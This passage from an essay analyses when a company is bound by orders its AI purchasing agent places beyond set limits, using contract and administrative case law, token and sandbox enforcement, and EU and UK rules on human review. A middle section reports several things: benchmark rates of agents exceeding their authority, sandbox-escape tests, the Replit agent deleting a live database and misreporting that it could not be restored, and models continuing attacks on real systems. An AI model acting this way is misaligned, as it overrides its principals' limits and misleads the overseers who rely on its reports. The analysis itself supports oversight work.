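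The Model Law may spread through other instruments. In September 2025 the Commonwealth adopted a Model Law on Digital Trade for its 56 member countries (Atkinson, 2026). According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, it replaces a 2002 model for implementing UNCITRAL's first electronic commerce law and is also meant to help members adopt the newer texts. The European Commission was considering whether to integrate the UN text into EU law, according to *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Its other options included recommendations and voluntary contract terms.

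In July 2026, UNCITRAL decided to do further work on automated contracting. ICLRC, a research centre that observed the session, reports in *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026) that this includes work with the European Law Institute on model contract terms.

In the United States, the Uniform Law Commission does not appear to have started a project on AI agents. None of the seven committees in its *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) deals with them. The closest subject in the Commission's *Study Committees* is the use of AI by state governments. Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026) lists the acts that members approved or debated at their July meeting, and none concerns AI agents. For now, an American seller would rely on the 1999 Act and the common law.

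### Two decisions about automated systems

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known case on a company's responsibility for its chatbot. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The reply linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt took the trip, applied, and got no refund.

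Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was less accurate than another. The tribunal awarded the customer, Moffatt, C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

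The decision supports attributing a chatbot's statements to the company that deploys it, but it doesn't show that a company must honour every deal its software makes. Moffatt won because the airline had negligently given him false information. The tribunal did not find that the chatbot had changed the terms of his ticket. The tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions do not bind courts.

*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), from Singapore's Court of Appeal, involved something closer to an unwanted order. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2 traded using automated software. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side cut the exchange off from outside price data. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when B2C2's software had too little market information. Quoine's software then closed out other customers' positions by buying ether from B2C2 at about that price,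 roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades.

The court held by a majority that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2, because the contract made completed trades irreversible. Quoine had argued that the trades were void for mistake. Under the law the court applied, that argument required B2C2 to have known that the other side was mistaken about a term of the contract. Because no human had made the trades, the majority looked at what the programmer knew and intended from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not set the fallback price to exploit anyone's mistake. In addition, the other customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades.

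Lord Mance dissented. He thought the test should be what an honest and reasonable trader would have concluded on learning what had happened. In his view, that trader would have seen at once that such prices could only result from a serious error.

His test seems better suited to AI agents. The majority could trace B2C2's trades to a programmer's choices because the software was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. Nobody who sets up a purchasing agent built on a language model chooses its prices or quantities that way. The majority's test would also let a seller keep almost any mistaken order as long as its software accepted the order before a person saw it. *Quoine* does not settle Order A, though, because neither side's software in that case had exceeded a limit set by its owner.

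### What the seller knows

The view applies only when the seller doesn't know about the limit. A seller who has read an email from the company saying "our system never orders above $5,000" cannot reasonably believe that an $8,000 order has the company's authority. The attribution argument gives much the same result, because a seller who knows about the limit also knows that the order is probably a mistake.

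If the agent orders 8,000 printers for an office of twelve people, the seller ought to suspect a mistake even if it has never heard of a cap. In American contract law, a party can generally avoid a contract for a basic mistake that the other side had reason to know about, unless the mistaken party had taken on that risk. The contract is then voidable, not void. But Order A was for $8,000, an ordinary amount for a business to spend, and a seller that does not know the cap cannot tell that the order exceeds it.

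The signed record of authority that Blycha and colleagues propose would show a company's limits to the seller's software. The Future of Privacy Forum describes protocols with a similar purpose and advises providers to consider how a merchant may perceive their agents' actions. The legal effect would depend on where the limit appears. Suppose each order carries a signed field with the maximum amount. Under section 15 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a business can receive an electronic record even if no individual is aware of it, as long as the record is in a form its system can process. Receiving a record is not the same as knowing what it contains, but a seller whose software received a $5,000 limit and confirmed an $8,000 order would struggle to show that it reasonably believed the agent had authority.

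A limit in a public register is weaker notice because the seller has to look for it. The law once treated outsiders as having read a company's registered constitution, which is why the bank in *Turquand* needed the court's help, but Britain has largely abandoned that approach. A private register would probably bind sellers who never consult it only if a legislature gave it that effect. Trade practice might have some of the same effect. If most sellers' systems checked these records automatically, a seller that switched off the check to avoid learning about limits would find it harder to claim that it had no reason to know of them.

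### Orders A and B under this view

If the seller had no notice of the cap and neither order looked unusual for that customer, both orders bind the company, which owes $8,000 for Order A and $3,000 for Order B. This holds whether the cap was a sentence in a prompt or a software check that failed. The company may discipline an employee or claim against its software vendor, but it cannot make the seller bear the loss.

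Notice of a limit affects the two orders differently. Once the seller knows about a flat $5,000 cap, it cannot safely accept Order A without checking with someone at the company who has the power to lift the cap. The agent's assurance that the cap no longer applies would not normally be enough, because an agent cannot give itself authority by claiming to have it.

Knowing about the approval rule is less damaging to the seller of Order B, because a seller who knows the rule knows that orders above $1,000 are possible once a manager has agreed. If the company's system normally releases such orders only after approval, the seller can reasonably infer from the order's arrival that the manager has agreed, much as the bank inferred the members' resolution from the sealed bond.

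In the 1993 English case *First Energy v Hungarian International Bank*, the Court of Appeal held a bank to a loan deal even though the customer knew that the bank's local manager had no power to approve it. The manager had written to the customer in terms that implied that head office had agreed, which it had not. The court held that a manager in that position had apparent authority to pass on head office's decisions. A company that lets its purchasing system mark orders as "approved" may likewise be bound when the mark is false.

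The seller loses this protection if the order arrives marked "approval pending", or if the manager has told the seller to wait. The seller may also lose it if its contract with the company requires the approval, for instance by requiring a manager's code on every order above $1,000. Order B would then lack something the seller had agreed to require.

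## The view that a limit binds only when software enforces it

Both legal views start from the point when the seller has received Order A. Many engineers think the company had already lost control by then, because its cap was only a sentence in a prompt. In their view, a limit that the model can disregard is only a request, and the company learns of a breach only after the money is spent. The penalties that keep a human buyer within the cap have no effect on the agent because, as Desai and Riedl point out, software does not worry about liability.

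Limits written in plain language can also be unclear. South and colleagues note that phrases such as "sensitive data" or "private emails" mean different things in different contexts, and that two instructions can conflict. They consider plain language convenient for stating limits but too unreliable to be the only means of enforcing them. A figure like $5,000 is clearer, but the company still depends on the model to apply it.

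Engineers also want to know what an agent could have done. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a research survey, recommends testing both how an agent behaves and which unauthorised effects remain possible. Suppose the purchasing agent has kept to its cap for a year, but its account accepts orders up to $50,000. A single bad order could still cost the company that much.

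### How software could refuse Order A

An access token is data that a program presents to a service instead of a password. With OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for such tokens, a traveller can let a calendar app access their airline bookings without giving it their airline password. The token's scope lists what the app may do, and the token normally expires after a set time.

South and colleagues would extend this system to AI agents with three linked tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third, a delegation token signed by the user, states what the agent may do and for how long. A service can check all three before acting on a request to determine who sent the agent and what limits that person set.

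Agents that start other agents need tokens whose permissions each holder can narrow but not widen. Zhou and Zhang mention a system that uses Macaroons, a type of token with this property. In the purchasing example, the seller issues a token for the company's account. The company adds the restriction "at most $5,000 per order" and gives the token to its purchasing agent. The agent starts a helper to buy printer toner, adds "at most $500 per order" to the token, and gives the helper that version.

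A one-way function makes the restrictions stick. Let K be a secret key that only the seller has, and let F be a function that turns a key and a piece of text into a short code, with no practical way to work back from the code to the key. The three parties compute three codes in turn:

- The seller computes s₀ = F(K, "company account") and gives s₀ to the company.
- The company computes s₁ = F(s₀, "at most $5,000") and gives s₁ to the purchasing agent.
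- The agent computes s₂ = F(s₁, "at most $500") and gives s₂ to the helper.

Each code comes with the list of restrictions used to compute it. When an order arrives, the seller starts from K, repeats the calculation for every restriction on the list, and compares the result with the code on the order. If the helper deletes the $500 restriction, the seller's calculation ends at s₁, which does not match the helper's s₂. The helper cannot work out s₁ because F cannot be reversed. The helper could add a restriction of "at most $50,000", but the $500 limit would still apply because the seller applies every restriction on the list.

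Now the purchasing agent sends Order A with its own token. The code is genuine, but the order is for $8,000 and the agent's limit is $5,000, so the seller's software refuses it and no contract forms. A $700 order from the helper would fail for the same reason, because the helper's limit is $500.

None of this helps if the helper can open the file where the purchasing agent keeps its $5,000 token. Engineers therefore run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. The helper's sandbox might contain only its own token and a connection to the seller.

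A company can also keep the credentials away from its agents. Zhou and Zhang describe systems in which an intermediary holds the credentials, checks each request from the agent and carries out only those that pass. This suits a company that wants to keep its cap private or buys from sellers whose systems do not support restricted tokens. The intermediary can also hold Order B, which is for $3,000, until the manager answers.

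The service that would carry out the action makes the last check. Zhou and Zhang explain why one check at the start is not enough, with the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. Permission to read a record does not include permission to send it to an outside company for processing, and neither includes permission to email the finished report to a client. Each service has to check the step it controls.

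Ibrahim and Li find ordinary OAuth tokens too rigid for this work because a token's contents are fixed when it is issued, and an agent can come up with actions that nobody listed in advance. The check they propose for each request could also consider current circumstances. For instance, an employee might let an agent read her mailbox only while the agent runs inside the company's network.

### Why software may be easier to restrain than a person

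Desai and Riedl argue that technical limits can restrain an AI agent more firmly than the law restrains a human one. Their argument rests on application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed formats in which programs exchange requests. An online shop's API might require a product number, an address, card details and proof of identity. If the shop or the bank behind it rejects any of these, the purchase fails, however persuasive the agent's reasoning.

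In one of their examples, a historian called Marla asks an agent to acquire references to an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book and tries to buy it for $24 million, a price reached because two sellers' pricing programs have been bidding against each other. Marla's card company declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit. The agent reports that it tried and failed to buy a book.

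The card company in this example enforced a limit it had set to protect itself from bad debts, and that limit helped Marla only because the price was absurd. A $900 charge for a book she would never have wanted could well have gone through. Order A would also go through if the company's card had a $50,000 limit. To get the protection that Desai and Riedl describe, a principal has to put its own limit into the system, such as the upper limit on eBay spending that they suggest.

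Desai and Riedl have a better answer for purchases that do go through. Marla can ask her bank to alert her to any transaction above $250, and she can contest a charge afterwards. They also expect commercial pressure to help. If an AI company's agents cause too many returns and disputed payments, sellers and banks can stop accepting the agents' requests.

Agents that operate a whole computer are harder to contain than agents that rely on APIs. An API-based agent can use only the APIs that someone has described to it, but an agent with control of the mouse, keyboard or command line can do almost anything a person at the same machine could. Desai and Riedl concede that such an agent is not limited to services it has been told about, but they think identity checks will still constrain it. That is plausible when the agent tries to open a new account, but not when it uses a browser in which its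 owner is already logged in, because the service treats the agent's actions as the owner's.

### Limits that software struggles to check

The $5,000 cap is an easy case because a program can compare two numbers. Companies also set limits by purpose, such as "buy only what the office needs" or "use customer records only to answer complaints", which are harder for software to check. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a set of tests for agents that use tools, groups tasks into families that share the same tools and workflow. Tasks within a family differ only in the facts that make the action authorised or forbidden, such as whether someone has given permission or whether the data is going to an internal destination. A rule based only on which tool the agent is using treats all of these tasks alike, so it will either block legitimate work or let the forbidden version through.

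A stricter program can examine the details of each request, including where the data is going, but it cannot determine the purpose unless the request includes it. South and colleagues similarly distinguish resources from tasks. Folders, accounts and websites are separate items that a company can list, so software can reliably enforce limits on them. Tasks are more open-ended, and a rule covering every acceptable way of doing one soon becomes long and complicated.

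Their solution is to translate the limit into formal access rules. A user writes that the agent may work in one project's folders but not in the financial folders. A language model turns this into rules, which the user corrects and approves before ordinary software enforces them. This works well for folders. But to translate "buy only what the office needs", the model would have to replace the purpose with a list of products, which would exclude some things the office needs and include others it doesn't. Zhou and Zhang warn that such rules are only as good as the translation.

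Permitted actions can also add up to something the company would have forbidden. Ten orders of $500 each comply with the helper's limit but together cost $5,000. A system can prevent this by keeping a running total, but simultaneous requests can cause errors. If $600 remains in the budget and two helpers each request $500 at the same moment, both requests may pass before the total changes. Zhou and Zhang note that one system for rejecting forbidden combinations depends on handling requests one at a time for this reason. Combinations across different tools are harder to catch. An agent may have permission to read the customer list and to send email, and the company may never have thought to forbid it from emailing the list. Software that tracks an agent's history can block this, but only if somebody has written a rule against it and the software observes both steps.

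Many services offer only credentials that are broader than the task. If a supplier gives each customer only one kind of login, an agent that orders toner can also cancel deliveries and change the bank details. South and colleagues give the example of an agent that logs in to a patient portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as a doctor and opens every record, including a video assessment that the agent cannot process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the doctor overlooks the standard note that the agent did not use all the information.

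Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs. Nobody knows in advance exactly what access an AI agent will need, because the agent chooses its steps as it works. Granting too little causes constant interruptions, so companies have a reason to grant more than the agent needs.

Enforcement can also be too strict. In the failed pump example, the manager's "whatever it costs" may have lifted the cap, but the software would still block an $8,000 order until somebody changed the setting. South and colleagues suggest using firm rules for common cases and asking a person about unusual ones. They acknowledge that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them.

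### Training models to keep to their limits

Developers therefore also try to make models follow limits that no software enforces. One example is OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Its 2025 versions require a model that works on its own for long periods to keep to a scope that the user has understood and confirmed. The scope should specify which smaller goals the model may pursue, which costs and side effects are acceptable, and when the model should stop to ask.

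In January 2026, Anthropic published a similar document, which it calls a constitution. Anthropic wants Claude to act as a conscientious professional would, including by staying within what it has been asked and authorised to do. If Claude cannot finish a task within its limits, Anthropic would rather it reported this than found a way around a safeguard. Claude should be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal or that a boundary doesn't apply. If another AI agent passes on an approval it has no power to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved the action, not as the approval itself. For Order B, a helper's message that "the manager is fine with this" would not be enough to count as approval.

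These documents describe what the developers want, and training has to produce it. Desai and Riedl explain that a model usually learns to predict text first. People or other models then rate its answers, and a second stage of training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. Desai and Riedl consider this a strong and underrated barrier against agents that cause harm.

However, avoiding harm and staying within authority are different skills. A model that has learned only to refuse dangerous requests would have no reason to refuse an unauthorized $8,000 order for good printers at a fair price. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested the two skills separately with pairs of tasks based on real cases. Agents exceeded their authority in 17.9% of runs when doing so caused direct harm and in 20.8% when it did not. If general caution about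 harm kept agents within their authority, the gap should have been much larger.

### How often models break limits

Zhang and colleagues found that agents acted outside their authority in 19.2% of runs overall, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across 24 configurations. Breaches were more common under ordinary task pressures (23.5%) than when an attacker planted instructions (17.6%), which suggests that a company should worry about agents overstepping their authority to finish a job as well as about attacks. Agents that consulted the principal before completing a task exceeded their authority less often than those that did not (14.0% versus 21.6%). Asking may have prevented some breaches, though agents that tend to ask may also be more careful in general.

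Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report worse results in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*. Each of their 648 tasks offered a permitted way to finish and an attractive shortcut that the agent had no authority to use. No attacker was involved. In more than 25,000 attempts by 13 models, they found that more capable models broke their limits more often, with the most capable doing so at rates of 43% to 61%. Most of the tasks could be completed within the limits, since at least one attempt succeeded without a breach in 86% of them.

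Compliance can also depend on who appears to have set the limit. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (June 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and Claude Code to check the free disk space on a server. The agents' login worked, but the server displayed a notice denying them access. When the researchers added to the prompt that the agent was authorised, GPT-4o stopped in only 20% of runs, while the other two still stopped every time. Claude Code treated the notice as more authoritative than the claim in the prompt. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but the experiment shows that the same written limit can stop one agent and not another.

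Anthropic's recent figures are the best evidence that models are improving. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox in more than 1,800 test scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by getting out. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Two other recent models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, had rates of 3.3% and 5.1%.

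Later that month, Anthropic researchers O'Rahilly and Kaviani described a test of this kind in more detail in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (2026). They gave models routine tasks in sandboxes with a known flaw and left something useful outside. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) explains that they counted separately how often a model looked or tried to reach outside, how often it used what was there, and how often it did so in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allowed. Recent models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate on the strictest measure was only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5.

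The researchers then put the limits in the model's instructions, adding a description of the sandbox and six rules, including one to stop and report when a task needed access the model did not have. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, this made models reach outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. The recent models then did so in at most about 2% of cases, but Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter.

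Six sentences in a prompt prevented most of the breaches without any repair to the sandbox, which is evidence against the view that an instruction-only limit is useless. But a deployer should not rely on the sentences alone, because the same rules worked much less well on a model that Anthropic had released only months earlier.

The models may also have behaved well because they suspected a test. Clubic reports that the four recent models raised this possibility in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The researchers could not tell whether suspicion or training made the newer models more careful. They attribute part of the improvement to training that discourages crossing boundaries, but according to Infobae, they do not think this fully explains the result for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic also warns that the rates do not estimate how often models break out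 in ordinary use, so a company cannot predict its losses by multiplying 3.1% by its number of orders.

The improvement at Anthropic and the finding by Cao and colleagues that more capable models break more limits could both be true, though they seem to conflict. A more capable model notices more shortcuts, but training can still affect whether it takes them. The two tests also measure different things, since a model can stay inside its sandbox and still use data or a tool that its user told it to leave alone.

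### When agents broke limits outside a test

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company moved to separate the databases its agent uses for development from those customers rely on. An engineer would say that this separation was the first real limit, because Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction.

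Desai and Riedl mention a similar case from February 2026, in which OpenClaw ignored a Meta security researcher's instructions about archiving her email and deleted messages. OpenClaw is an agent that runs on the user's own computer and can enter any command the user can.

Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 are more complicated, because the technical limit failed first. The company was testing its models' hacking skills in environments built by an outside partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had left them connected, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products. Anthropic later searched about 481 million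 transcripts for similar cases and found no others as serious.

The models in the first three incidents responded in different ways to signs that their targets were real. Mondaq's *The Containment Failure We Warned About Just Happened Again*, a legal commentary, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and carried on. Mythos 5 noticed the signs but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, the kind of conclusion Anthropic's constitution warns against. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The commentary takes this as a sign that restraint can be trained, but still argues that companies should treat isolation as a main safeguard, not a backup.

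Mythos 5 also went beyond its task in a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model tried to attack a real software project unrelated to the test, but failed. In the institute's investigation, the model continued even when told that its target was a real person who could be harmed. When Anthropic reran the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

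Anthropic's four incidents are evidence against relying on enforcement alone as much as against relying on instructions. Everyone involved believed that the environment was cut off from the internet, and when that turned out to be false, the only safeguard left was the model's restraint. The purchasing company would therefore be safer putting its $5,000 cap in both the token and the prompt. If the seller's software fails to check the token, the model may still follow the prompt. If the model doesn't, the company can argue that the order exceeded the agent's actual authority.

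## The view that human approval is part of the decision itself

If software holds Order B until the manager clicks "approve", most engineers would call the approval step binding. Some courts and regulators would also ask what the manager did before clicking. In their view, certain decisions require a person to consider the matter and reach a conclusion, and if nobody has done so, either no decision exists or the organisation had no right to make it.

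The view draws some support from the way legislatures grant power. A statute often lets an official act only if the official "is satisfied" that certain circumstances exist, and when software fills in a template, no official has made that judgment. Another argument is based on fairness. A driver whose account has been blocked for fraud may have an innocent explanation, but it can help only if someone with the power to unblock the account hears it.

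### The letter that recorded no decision

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. A tax officer named Celantano discussed the debt with both men, then entered some details into a computer template for bulk letters. The resulting letter said that the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and that this "payout figure" included interest. Celantano did not read it before it went out. Pintarich gave his bank a copy, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that it had sent the letter in error and that he still owed interest.

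Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest and could not decide the matter again. The Federal Court of Australia rejected his argument by two judges to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The majority agreed with him that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would settle the whole debt. But they held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter met only the second requirement, because Celantano had not yet considered whether to cancel the interest.

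Celantano believed that an internal rule required a more senior officer to approve any cancellation above $75,000. Both sides accepted that he had legal authority to cancel the full amount, so the rule did not limit his power. It still weakened Pintarich's case, because it explained why Celantano had not made up his mind.

Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. In his view, if Celantano had dictated a letter, then signed it without checking and missed a typing error, the letter would have been a decision, and it made no difference that a template introduced the error here. He added that a court order is still a decision even if it doesn't express what the judge intended. He also thought the majority's idea of a decision was becoming outdated,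 because government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

The judges also disagreed about how often this would happen. The majority conceded that the result might seem unfair and might make official letters less reliable, but they considered the facts unusual. Kerr doubted that such cases would stay rare as officials came to depend more on automated systems. Kerr's view has held up better since then, given how much text organisations now send without anyone reading it.

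Kerr's dissent also distinguishes a defective decision, which often stands until a court sets it aside, from no decision at all. The tax office had chosen not to argue that the letter was a defective decision, so the only issue was whether a decision existed.

In October 2018, Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal because the appeal had too little prospect of success, according to Campbell (2018), in *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, took the case as a reason to ask whether traditional doctrines of administrative law still suit automated government. The case did not settle whether the tax office owed Pintarich something on other grounds. He argued that the letter formed a contract, or that the office could not go back on what it had led him to believe, but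 all three judges in the earlier appeal held that he had raised these arguments too late.

The majority's rule let the organisation benefit from its own failure to supply a human decision. A company might make the same argument about Order B, telling the seller that nobody had decided to buy anything. The argument would probably fail, because *Pintarich* concerned a statutory power given to officials, whereas courts usually judge a contract by what each side's conduct conveyed to the other. The American and UN texts on automated contracts also rule out objecting to a deal on the ground alone that no human reviewed it. Even for public powers, a legislature can change the rule. Kerr mentioned an Australian statute on business names that treats a computer's decision as the agency's own.

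### The European right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

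There are three exceptions. Software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must also provide suitable safeguards.

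Under article 22's main rule, therefore, a person has to take part before there is a decision, whereas under the exceptions the software's decision takes effect first and a person may be asked to reconsider it. Only the main rule really fits the view that human judgement is part of the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has limited how far an organisation can satisfy the main rule by having software produce a score and leaving the final decision to someone else. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete some entries. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret and said that its customers made the actual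 decisions.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) treated the calculation of a credit score as an automated decision in itself, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a consumer's loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the consumer could be left without an explanation, because the rules on automated decisions would not require the credit agency SCHUFA to explain its method and the bank did not know it.

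The CJEU also described article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies and the organisation provides the required safeguards.

The ruling depends on a finding about how lenders use the score in practice (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A court might rule differently if a lender regularly departed from the score. The same reasoning could apply to an AI agent that only "recommends" which job applicants to reject. If the manager follows its recommendation nearly every time, a court could treat the recommendation as the decision, whatever the company calls it.

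### Uber's two reviewers

The SCHUFA case was about where a decision takes place, while a dispute between Uber and its drivers was about how much a human reviewer must contribute to it. Uber used software to detect possible fraud and closed the accounts of four drivers who sued. Uber argued that people had made the decisions. Its employees had to look at facts beyond the software's output, and an account could be closed only if two members of a specialist team agreed.

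The Amsterdam District Court accepted this as meaningful human intervention (De Clercq, *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*). In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the four drivers, concluding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Turner 2023).

Uber lost largely because it could not show what its reviewers had contributed. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the company did not explain how the reviewers had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. TaxiPoint reports that the reviewers worked remotely from an office in Krakow and that Uber had not made their qualifications clear. The court thought real human involvement was plausible in the fourth driver's case because Uber had interviewed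 the driver before closing the account.

BDK Advokati derive a test of meaningful involvement from this. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must base it on all the relevant data. The person affected must also have a real chance to respond before the organisation decides. The Dutch data protection authority took a similar position in draft guidance in March 2025. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* describes the guidance as requiring reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the software and to use it when the case calls for it.

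The chance to respond is probably the least settled part of this test. The main rule in article 22 does not expressly require an interview, and in the Uber case the interview mattered as evidence that a person had been involved. A reviewer could study a file carefully and reject the software's conclusion without speaking to the driver. An organisation that skips the interview will need another way to prove that its reviewers did more than confirm the software's result.

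Records of approvals would not be enough for that. A log of two employees clicking "confirm" proves only that the approval step took place, which Uber's procedure already required. More useful evidence would show which documents the reviewers opened, what they wrote about the case and how often they disagreed with the software. Whether reviewers can keep up that attention through hundreds of cases is a separate, empirical question.

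### The UK's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The government can also specify by regulation what does and does not count as meaningful involvement.

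The British test therefore resembles the one from the Uber case, but passing it matters less. The EU prohibits significant automated decisions unless an exception applies. The UK now generally allows them if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK keeps tighter restrictions on decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

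For most decisions, Parliament has thus made human judgement a remedy that people can request afterwards. A British company can automatically reject a loan application without breaking the law, but it acts unlawfully if it then ignores the applicant's request for a person to review the case. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a decision is incomplete until a person has made it.

The EU may move in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land reports that the proposal would let an organisation make a decision by automated means alone even if a human could have made it.

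### Two people for a biometric match

The EU's AI Act goes further than article 22 in one narrow area. Its article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people responsible must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to stop the system with a button or similar procedure, but these requirements do not oblige anyone to approve each output.

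Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the deployer may not act or make a decision based on a remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by their face, unless at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The explanatory text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces justifies this requirement on the grounds that an incorrect match can have serious consequences for the person identified. The two people may come from the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator.

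The word "separately" is important because it at least requires each person to examine the match. Uber's procedure also required two people to agree, yet the appeal court was not persuaded that they had contributed anything. A second approval adds little protection if the reviewer sees only that the first reviewer has approved.

According to an annotated text of *Article 14*, the two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match can do the most harm in these areas.

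The requirement also does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the group of systems that includes biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that systems already on the market before the relevant date will be covered only if their design changes significantly after it.

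Paragraph 5 comes close to making approval a condition of acting, since it allows no action "unless" two people have confirmed the match. But it is written as a requirement for the safeguards around the system, and it does not specify what happens to an action taken without confirmation. If a stadium's system wrongly matches a fan to someone on its list of banned visitors, and a single guard cancels the fan's season ticket, the stadium has broken the rule. The contract and national law determine whether the cancellation has any effect.

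### Insurers that promised a clinician

A contract can also require human review. Two American lawsuits concern health insurers that told their members a clinician would make certain decisions and then, according to the members, left those decisions to software.

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, patients and their families allege that the insurer used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors to decide when to stop paying for care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal court in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but it allowed the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to continue. UnitedHealth had told members in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the court could consider whether the company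 had kept that promise without reviewing Medicare's rules.

*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* is about a program called PxDx, which compares a patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for it. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors then signed off on denials in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In March 2025 a federal court in California allowed part of the case to proceed. Under the health plan's terms, a medical director decides whether treatment is medically necessary, and the judge did not accept that this wording let an algorithm decide.

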